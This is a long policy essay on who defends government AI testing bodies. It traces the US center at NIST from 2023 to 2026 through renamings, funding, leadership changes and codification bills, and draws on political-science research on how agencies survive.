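# Who would defend an AI safety institution after it is created

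## What it means for an oversight body to have defenders

An AI testing body is a government organisation that evaluates AI models, mostly the most capable ones, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Governments began to set up these bodies in late 2023, usually by executive decision rather than by statute. A later president or minister can close a body created this way, cut its funding or give it other work, and whether they do depends partly on who would object.

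A constituency of a public body is a group that would lose something concrete if the body closed and that can act politically to prevent the closure. Millions of people who would each be slightly less safe are not a constituency if none of them would notice the closure, nor is a professor who is furious about it but can't get any legislator to respond.

The US testing body is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It started as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, abbreviated CAISSI, in autumn 2026; "the US center" refers to all three. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads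 unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, examines foreign systems for back doors, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome. By May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were pre-deployment tests, which evaluate a model before its public release. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

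The center lacks approval power, the legal authority to stop a product from being sold until the regulator agrees. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets out a voluntary testing framework and expressly gives no authority for licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Britain's AI Security Institute ("the UK institute", called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) does similar work inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release, studies how well their safeguards hold, and also depends on developers' cooperation for access before release. The US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

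### How such a body can be lost

Closure is the obvious way to lose a public body, but there are others.

- Abolition: the government shuts the body down, as it did the US Bureau of Mines in the 1990s.
- Loss of funds: the law that created the body stays on the books and the money stops, which is how Congress ended its Office of Technology Assessment.
- Change of mandate: the staff and the budget survive and the job changes.
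- Absorption: another agency takes over the work, as the State Department did in 1999 with the United States Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, two of the cases that *Adverse consequences of the politics of agency design for presidential management* mentions.

The last two are harder to see from outside, and to judge. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which has about 280 members and was founded alongside the US center, dropped "safety" from its name and took on a new scope. Yet one of its six new task groups works on chemical and biological security, so some of the old purpose remains. In October 2026 the White House planned to move three senior officials of the center into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which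 cited the news site The Information. Some critics feared that the center's findings could be softened in deference to the industry, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

Congress can authorize an oversight body without funding it. An authorization permits the body to exist or to spend, while a separate law, an appropriation, gives it money, normally for a single year. Codification means writing into statute a body that executive action created. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to codify the US center. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a House Republican bill that would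 give the center a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation. The bill would only authorize that sum, and the legislators who write the appropriation could supply less, or nothing.

### Why support starts out weak

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each of them gets the benefit whether or not they help to secure it. Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect is. Say that a testing body prevents $1 billion of harm a year in a country of 330 million people. Each person's share is about $3. If *V* is the total benefit, *n* the number of people, *c* the cost of taking part and *p* the amount by which one person's effort raises the body's chance of survival, then a self-interested person takes part only if

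*p* × *V* / *n* > *c*.

When *V* / *n* is $3 and *p* is close to zero, a person's expected benefit from sending a letter in the body's defense is less than the price of the stamp. But a single company to which the same body is worth $5 million a year can spend $200,000 on a lobbyist and come out ahead if the lobbyist raises the body's chance of survival by more than four percentage points.

*Power and Political Institutions*, by the political scientist Terry Moe, summarises Olson as concluding that such groups typically organise only under coercion or with "selective incentives", benefits that go only to those who contribute, such as a trade association's private market data. Moe adds that later work in game theory made cooperation look much more likely where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. That helps a few dozen AI companies or a community of safety researchers much more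 than it helps the public at large.

The American elections of November 2026 complicate Olson's logic. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, and that more than two dozen House members have since joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. So a diffuse public can care about AI, and politicians can notice. But the poll question combined AI and data centers, and a voter who is angry about a nearby data center does not necessarily have a view on a $10 million unit of the Commerce Department. Public alarm can help create a testing body, but it is unlikely to protect that body's funding in the fifth annual budget round.

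James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who studied American agencies, also considered the people who bear a policy's costs. His scheme sorts policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he developed it most fully in the last chapter of his 1980 book of the same name, after sending students into government agencies to test economic theories of regulation that he thought were misguided. The examples in brackets come from a Stanford teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

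| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| Costs spread over many | Client politics (rivers and harbors projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Where AI testing belongs in this table depends on whether the testing is compulsory. One compulsory example is the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, wait 30 days for a review (or 60, with an extension), and generally carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. A handful of firms would bear the cost and everybody else would share the benefit. This is entrepreneurial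 politics, where a policy needs a politician or campaigner to organise on behalf of beneficiaries who will not organise themselves, and often needs a disaster to get attention.

The voluntary testing that the US center actually does looks more like client politics, though not entirely, because the public benefits too. Taxpayers fund it at about three cents a head, and the firms that sign up presumably get something out of it. OpenAI, whose models are among those the center exists to test, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. A client would make that request, but so might a firm that sincerely wanted better oversight. The firms under test are probably the easiest defenders to recruit, and one reason they like the center may be that it cannot stop them. Relying on them risks capture, in which an industry steers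 its regulator away from the public interest and toward the industry's own.

Wilson's scheme classifies *changes* in policy, a detail that gets lost when people use it to label agencies. Gustavsson (1980) makes this point in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* when comparing it with a rival scheme by Theodore Lowi, which sorts policies by the kind of coercion they involve. Creating a body is one change and closing it ten years later is another, and the costs and benefits may fall on different people each time.

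### How a program acquires its defenders

That movement of stakes over time is a large part of policy feedback, in which a policy, once in force, creates or changes the groups that later support or attack it. Wilson's *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* describes a very clear case. After the American Civil War, Union veterans with a permanent disability from their service could claim a pension, as could the widows of men who had died. The veterans' organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, pressed for more. In 1879 Congress backdated pensions to the day of discharge, and in 1890 it dropped the requirement that the disability come from the war. By 1891 the Pension Office had more than 6,000 officials, and the pensions had created a second group with a stake in them that nobody had planned for, the thousands of private attorneys who made a living from the claims.

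Defenders also do not have to be numerous. Between 1950 and 1970, on Wilson's figures, the number of American farms fell from about 5.6 million to under three million, while government payments to farmers rose from $283 million to $3.2 billion. This is consistent with Olson's argument about small groups. Wilson acknowledges that defenders can lose. A crisis or scandal can break the pattern, and a determined president cut the local poverty programs of the Office of Economic Opportunity despite bitter opposition in Congress and the courts.

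Pensions and farm payments give people money, but a testing body mostly produces reports. Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* separates two kinds of feedback. A policy can give people resources and incentives, such as money, a job, access to officials, or an investment that pays off only while the policy lasts. It can also change how people interpret the world, including what they know about a problem, what they regard as normal and whom they hold responsible. A company that has built a team to work with government testers has a material stake, which is the first kind of feedback, while the second kind includes a change in a legislator's beliefs, such as coming to assume that somebody checks a powerful model before release.

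Material stakes are easier to find and count than beliefs, but they give a group reason to defend whatever delivers the benefit, which may not be the testing. People who believe in the testing could defend the testing itself, so their support would be more valuable to a safety body. The body can win that support only if people see its work. By November 2026, the US center had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News, and few people have reason to believe anything about a body whose results they don't see.

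### Why opponents get a say in the design

Feedback also requires a body that works well enough for somebody to miss it if it were gone. Moe argued in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, that many agencies are not built to work well. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of old graduate-student notes with a warning about its accuracy, quotes his thesis as "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

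Moe argues that the winning side usually has to compromise to pass a law, which gives the losing side leverage over the agency's design. The losing side asks for a structure that hinders performance, appointments that politicians can control, and procedures that let it appeal and delay. Moe's examples include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety agency, where business secured a fragmented set of arrangements as a condition of compromise. The winners also do some damage because they expect to lose power one day, so they protect the agency from future politicians with rigid mandates and procedures that they would never choose on technical grounds. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* also takes up this argument. The president then adds another layer of control.

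The US center never went through this bargain, since no statute created it. It still has several of the features that the opponents in Moe's account would ask for. It can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and two White House officials have helped to manage it at the commerce secretary's invitation, according to CNA. A body that rests on executive action is open to political direction from the start, so these features are not evidence of hostile design.

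Codification would therefore give opponents a part in negotiating the law, with every chance to write in the weaknesses that Moe describes. In return, the center would gain the protection of what political scientists call veto points, the many places in the American system where a committee, a chamber or a president can stop a bill. Moe observes that it may take a strong coalition to create an agency, but a weaker or entirely different one can protect it, because its defenders only have to block new legislation. Blocking works against abolition and formal changes to the mandate, but much less well against a loss of funding, because appropriations are themselves new legislation, needed every year. A stopgap bill can carry the old funding forward for a while, but the defenders of a small body eventually have to get new funding passed.

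### Four questions for any would-be defender

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply to any group that might stand up for a public body.

1. What would the group lose? A general preference for safety does not count. A cost that somebody in the group would have to enter in a budget does.
2. Is it organised? A group that already has staff and dues for other reasons has got past Olson's problem.
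3. Can it reach those who decide? The people who decide may be an appropriations subcommittee, a minister or a single White House official, and access to one is no use with another.
4. Does it want the body's oversight function preserved, or only its name and its convenience?

An invented case shows why the last question needs asking separately. Suppose a small country has a Model Testing Office, which spends $8 million a year testing AI systems that read medical scans and awards a seal to those that pass. Forty hospital groups buy these systems. Their insurers want proof that somebody has evaluated each one, and accept either the office's seal or the hospital group's own tests, which would cost each group about $300,000 a year.

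If the office closed, the hospitals would together face a bill of $12 million a year, more than the office costs to run. They have long been organised through an association that negotiates drug prices. Their access to government is more limited. The association sees the health minister every month, but the office belongs to the industry ministry, where the association knows hardly anyone, so it would have to persuade the health minister to press the industry minister. On the first three questions, the hospitals still look like a decent constituency, and a government that announced the closure could expect opposition from them.

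Suppose instead that a new government keeps the office, the budget and the seal, but replaces the tests with a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. Insurers still accept the seal. The hospitals suffer no measurable loss and their seals arrive sooner, so the association that would have fought a closure has no reason to object. If the hospitals were liable in court when a system with a seal missed a tumour, a worthless seal would cost them money, and they would have a reason to fight for the tests.

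## The US AI testing center from 2023 to 2026

The US center's experience has been similar to the hospitals'. It stayed open from its creation in 2023 to December 2026, and Congress gave it the same amount of money three years in a row. But it changed its name twice, lost two leaders between April and July 2026, and stopped publishing its results because the administration told it to. Its many defenders during this time included OpenAI, trade associations, safety campaigners and members of Congress from both parties. Most of them asked for a statute and a bigger budget, neither of which would necessarily have prevented those losses.

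### Two letters and no law

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 by executive decision, without a law establishing it. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News. A presidential election was a year away, so anyone who wanted the institute to outlast the Biden administration had to move quickly.

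The first organised attempt to get a law passed was a letter of 29 July 2024 to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy nonprofit, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, led it. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists more than 45 signatories, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the National Retail Federation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Palantir and the Free Software Foundation, which seem to agree on little else, also signed.

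The letter probably drew such a wide range of signers because it asked for so little. The passages that Gastfriend quotes describe the center as a place where experts from industry and government develop voluntary standards, which make AI less risky to adopt. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes a further argument, that without such a body the United States might lose its lead to countries already developing their own tests and standards. Even a retailer can agree to these arguments, since they leave open what should happen when a model does badly in a test, whether the public should see the result, and who should choose the director.

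The letter came shortly before the Senate committee considered the Future of AI Innovation Act, a codification bill with three Democratic and three Republican sponsors. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, according to MeriTalk, and the House Science Committee advanced a bill of its own. In October the same two organisations led a second letter, with more than 60 signatories, asking Congress to pass a codification bill before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling codification "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" in the time left.

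Congress passed neither bill, and both lapsed in January 2025. Committee leaders from both parties and much of the industry had backed codification, but a bill with broad support still needs someone to give it floor time ahead of other business. Signing a letter takes a company almost no effort, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence of how hard any signatory will push when floor time is short.

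### A new name on the same budget

The Trump administration could have closed the center with a memo when it took office, but kept it. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced "safety" in the center's name with "standards" and "innovation". FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the change as a rebranding. Being renamed was a mild outcome for a body that the previous president had created and no statute protected. It is hard to tell whether the 2024 letters contributed to this, but they contained an industry-backed argument that the center would help AI adoption, and they emphasized standards and innovation.

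The center's funding also stayed the same, at $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. President Trump signed the 2026 spending act for the Commerce Department and several other agencies on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Roll Call describes the center's share for that year as "up to" $10 million, which sounds more like a ceiling than a guarantee. The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. The loan brings its 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so about a third of that money is borrowed.

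The Senate's 2027 bill for Commerce, Justice and the science agencies totals $81.06 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The center's $10 million is about one eight-thousandth of that. Legislators have little reason to look for savings in such a small sum, but they may not bother to fight for it either.

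### The director and the reports

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, after he had led the center for four days. Several officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a quarrel between the president and one company can exclude many qualified candidates.

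The 2024 coalition could not help, because it worked by persuading committees to pass a bill, and choosing a director did not require one. According to CNA, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the center that month: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Chris Fall succeeded Burns and resigned in July. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety and a former leader of alignment research at OpenAI, left at about the same time, according to *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

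In May the White House had the center take down its announcement of the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the president's executive order on testing, according to Hindustan Times. The center was still not publishing them in November.

The officials and advisers on the other side had different reasons. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to national security, and some colleagues suspected that Cairncross also wanted more control over the process. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how well a model carries out cyberattacks could interest attackers as well as defenders, but it better justifies withholding particular findings than stopping the reports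 altogether. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing would slow deployment, whichever agency did it. Nobody in the Wall Street Journal's account asked for the center to be closed.

OpenAI was the most visible defender. It discussed the center's importance with administration officials and, in a policy blueprint that same month, called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. Some officials were also unhappy, because they thought the executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, but the reports did not resume. The center kept testing models internally, and developers with agreements could still get its feedback on their own products, so outside researchers, legislators and the public lost the most from the missing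 reports.

The center was also losing influence over decisions. Transformer reported that the center was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The center's staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Sacks and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal in June that the halt to publication had put the center's future in jeopardy. Transformer wrote in July that the center "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined", and events since then fit that assessment better than the June account.

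### What Congress offered

Members of Congress spent 2026 trying to give the center the law that it had missed in 2024. Four measures matter.

| Measure | What it would do for the center | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Codify it and add testing duties | Sponsors reintroduced it on 26 February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Codify it and authorize $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | Released on 4 June, then split into 11 bills |
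| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Codify it and authorize $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Nothing; its duties go mainly to a new under secretary of commerce | Introduced on 23 July, now under revision |

A lack of opposition was not enough to raise the center's authorization in H.R. 9363 above $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher figure, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. In July, Kratsios told the committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the specialists it needs can earn much more in private companies.

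Obernolte withdrew his amendment. According to Roll Call, he said publicly that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Two sources told Transformer that he withdrew it because a House rule stops a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and the ceiling for the center was $20 million. Both explanations could be true. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

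The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte had drafted with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered five times as much, more funding than the center had ever been offered. It combined the center's codification with preemption, a provision stopping states from passing their own laws on how companies develop frontier models. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the union federation AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation both objected to the preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation had led the 2024 letters and was one of the center's most active supporters, but it opposed the bill because of this provision, which did not concern the center. Carson said that tying the states' hands would be "a generational mistake".

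That position was reasonable. For a group that cares about AI safety in general, state laws that bind developers may well be worth more than a $90 million increase for a federal unit that can't bind anybody. But it means that advocacy groups will not defend the center unconditionally, and legislators who control its funding can attach conditions that these groups will reject. Splitting the draft into separate bills took the center out of the preemption dispute, but left it in a small bill that would have to compete for floor time.

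The safety rules from the draft went into the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Those companies would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill as introduced never mentions the center, and that the new under secretary's office would lack the dedicated funding and special hiring authority in the June draft. If Congress passed both bills in that form, the Commerce Department would have one AI office with the testers and another with most of the legal duties, and companies would pay more attention to the second.

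Writing the center into law might not have prevented the losses of 2026 either. Unless the law protected the director's tenure or required publication, the White House could still do what it did in April and June. According to Transformer, H.R. 9363 would even order a study of moving the center out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered putting it in the Department of Energy, War or State.

### Closer to the president

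The center changed its name for the second time in autumn 2026, adopting "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Using his term may protect the center under this president but leave it more exposed under the next one. Under the October plan, the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts are consistent, but the evidence for the details is thin. The Associated Press relied on two anonymous former officials, and the October plan became public through an unnamed White House official.

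Critics see a loss of independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which signed the July 2024 letter, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The critics' best evidence is that Cairncross, who told the center to stop publishing, would supervise the three officials. The arrangement is also unwritten, which makes it difficult for a congressional committee to examine or amend.

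The export-control episode supports the more hopeful view of the move. The center had tested the model, but the people around the president made the decision and the center had little say in it. The White House official who described the October plan similarly said that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Kratsios has also argued before Congress for more resources, which is more than most of the center's supervisors have done in public.

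Both views could be right, since the center might advise the president more and inform everyone else less. So far there is more evidence of the second change than the first. The reports have stopped, and the allocation in November was still $10 million. A White House request for a larger budget would be a good reason to reconsider this assessment. Even then, a supporter in the White House may leave when the president does, or lose interest much sooner.

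### How much credit the defenders deserve

The record doesn't show that the center survived because of its defenders. The officials who acted against it in 2026 wanted control of its leadership, its publications and its place in the testing process, and they could get all three without closing it. OpenAI's talks with the administration may have prevented something worse, but there is no public evidence that they did.

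The defenders kept the center on friendly terms with both parties in Congress, which may have helped in the annual budget rounds, and got a codification bill through committee in two successive Congresses. But they had no success in disputes where somebody powerful opposed them. Burns did not return, and the reports did not reappear. Nearly everybody agreed that the center needed more money, but this led only to a figure in a bill.

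### December 2026 and the next Congress

In early December 2026, a stopgap law known as a continuing resolution was funding the federal government until 11 December. The White House budget office was preparing for another lasting until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Such a law can include exceptions, and the budget office had requested some for a NASA moon program and submarines, among other things. Without its own exception, the center would stay at about its 2026 funding level.

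Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that by late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills for 2027 and the Senate had passed none. Patty Murray, who will lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted to leave the decisions to the incoming Democratic majorities. Those majorities will still need 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature. Akin expects Murray and her House counterpart, Rosa DeLauro, to insist on limits to "pocket rescissions", in which a president proposes to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress responds. Such limits would help a small body that an administration had lost interest in, because an appropriation does not ensure that the money gets spent.

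The annual defense bill was also unfinished. It is one of the few bills that Congress passes nearly every year, so legislators try to attach other measures to it. This year's push over AI in the bill has concerned exports of advanced chips to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). For the center, Obernolte hoped instead to combine the bills in his package for a vote in December, but none of them had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January will lapse, as the two codification bills of 2024 did.

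Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they have made many promises about AI. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Since the election, incoming leaders have promised to investigate chip exports and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, and Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, as Lau and colleagues report. Several senators want a new committee for AI, but some incoming leaders of existing committees would rather not share their jurisdiction.

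An investigation of Nvidia does not help fund the center, and some of these plans could bypass it. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, intends to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction and assess the causes through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. One might have expected a government testing body to do this. Legislators who have not seen a published report from the center for months may not think to ask it.

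Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revised bill would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This change should address much of Americans for Responsible Innovation's objection, but it also gives up much of what technology companies wanted from a federal law. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

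Maria Cantwell is probably the center's best-placed supporter in the new Congress. She will chair the Senate Commerce Committee (Steptoe, *The Topline*, 2026), and she sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024 and 2026. If she reintroduces it in January, the bill will be in its third Congress, and as chair she can decide when the committee takes it up.

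## How long new agencies survive and when they gain defenders

The US center turned three in November 2026. For American agencies founded since the Second World War, the risk of closure has tended to peak between the second and fifth years, so the center is at an age when the risk is high. The two best-known studies reach different conclusions about whether a statute would protect it and how often agencies close.

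### Two counts of dead agencies

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, compared the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, 27 had died by 1973, or about 15%. Spread over fifty years, that is a hazard rate (the chance that an agency alive at the start of a year is terminated during that year) of roughly 0.3%. Dividing the 27 deaths by all 421 agencies in the data gives a death rate of 6%, which is too low because more than half of the 421 began after 1923 and are included only because they survived to 1973.

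*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) instead followed agencies from their founding. It covers those founded between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the federal government's official manual, excluding advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure printed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a combined total of about 6,550 years, so their average risk of ending was 3.8% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's figure.

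Differences between the samples explain much of the gap. Kaufman's data would not include an agency that Congress founded in 1933 and closed in 1946, because it did not exist in either of the two years he compared. Many of the agencies he did include were already well established by 1923, so their survival rate probably understates the risk to new agencies. Agencies within cabinet departments may also be safer than independent ones. Lewis adds that agencies founded before 1933 were more likely to have a statutory basis, so some of them may have been more durable.

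Lewis's figures overstate how often the government stops doing an agency's work, because of how he defines termination. He counts an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He therefore counts the National Biological Service as terminated, although most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. Four law-enforcement agencies ended when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, but enforcement of the drug laws continued.

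Survival figures can also miss an agency's loss of its function. Lewis does not count a change of name alone as a death, so his data would have shown the center surviving both of its renamings. The data would not have recorded the removal of its director or the end of its published reports. The center was so small that it might not have been in the data at all, because Lewis excluded offices too minor for the manual.

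*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked federal programs, meaning the activities that Congress funds, rather than the organisations that run them. Brown University political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised its figures in an interview with Matt Grossmann on the podcast *The Science of Politics*. In each of its first ten years, a program has a 4 to 5% chance of changing form or dying, including a 1% chance of outright termination. About 15% of programs die within twenty years. Congress therefore changes three or four young programs for every one it kills, and what has happened to the center is closer to a change than a termination.

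Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, returned to Lewis's agencies after removing the temporary ones and a few errors.

| Study | Sample | What counts as an ending | Endings | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 421 agencies in executive departments in 1923 or 1973 | Disappearance between the two dates | 27 | About 0.3%, for those alive in 1923 |
| Lewis | 426 agencies founded 1946–1997 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | 251 | 3.8% |
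| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same agencies | Official termination, with a new name, functions, staff and organisation | 227 | 3.6% |
| Berry and colleagues | Federal programs in their first ten years | Outright termination, or any ending or change of form | | 1%, or 4–5% |

### Hostile presidents and missing statutes

Lewis found that an agency's risk of being terminated is about 67% higher when the president comes from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk is about twice as high when one party holds both Congress and the White House, because the agency's defenders are less likely to control either branch. An agency created when one party held both, and operating when the other party holds both, is about 20% less likely to last ten years. Berry and colleagues found a similar pattern for programs. A Congress is most likely to end, alter or cut a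 program it inherits when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that enacted it.

The Bureau of Agricultural Economics is an uncomfortable precedent for a testing body, because it also produced analysis. According to Lewis, it angered some members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' organisation, consistently opposed it. When the Eisenhower administration took office, the new agriculture secretary closed the bureau and moved its functions to two other services.

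By Lewis's measures, the past two years have been unfavorable for the center, because the president was from the other party and that president's party controlled Congress. Divided government from January 2027 should help. But party is only a rough measure of support. Lewis counts Congress as friendly to an agency if the party that controls the House also controlled it when the agency was created. Republicans controlled the House in November 2023, so the incoming Democratic majority would count as unfriendly to the center, even though many of its members campaigned for AI safeguards.

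Creating an agency by statute appears to improve its chances of survival considerably. Lewis estimates that agencies created by statute are about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action, though Kaufman found no difference. Carpenter and Lewis distinguished between kinds of executive action, and their estimates imply that an agency created by a department's own order is about a third less likely to end in a given year than one created by the president's executive order. An agency created by statute is about two-thirds less likely to end than one created by the president's order. The center probably belongs with the departmental agencies, since the Commerce Department set it up.

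Lewis offers two reasons for the advantage of statutory agencies. Only legislation can end a statutory agency, and it can more easily win supporters on the committees that authorize and fund it. But Congress mostly passes statutes for bodies that somebody already wants. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the supporters who got the law passed, and writing an existing body with lukewarm supporters into law could protect it less than Lewis's estimate suggests.

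The estimate may also be too low for today, because for much of the period, until 1983, a president could use a reorganization plan to end a statutory agency. Presidents may regain this power. The Reorganizing Government Act would let the president send such plans to Congress on a fast track, according to Rolling Stone's *GOP Bill Would Legalize DOGE and Let Trump Dismantle Everything*. The article appeared after the administration had folded what remained of the US Agency for International Development into the State Department.

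### Why the first years are dangerous

Political scientists have disagreed about how an agency's risk of being abolished changes with age. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi thought the risk was highest at the start and fell steadily as the agency built ties with the groups it served. Theories of agency design like Moe's imply instead that an agency is safest at the start, when the coalition that created it is still in power, and grows more vulnerable as that coalition breaks up.

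Carpenter and Lewis proposed a model in which politicians learn about an agency from rare events such as a scandal or a safety disaster. Let *Z*(*t*) be the losses that an agency has caused by age *t*, whether by failing at its job or by departing from its creators' wishes, and let *λ* be the losses that an average agency causes in a year. The agency's excess losses are then

*S*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) − *λt*,

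leaving aside a starting value. The politician closes the agency the first time that

*S*(*t*) > *C* + *w*,

where *C* is the cost of closing it and *w* is the value of waiting for more information. Closing an agency is practically irreversible, so *w* is positive, and a politician will put up with an agency for a while even after its excess losses have passed *C*. The model predicts a hazard that starts near zero, because nobody has learned anything yet, rises as bad agencies reveal themselves, and falls once the worst have gone.

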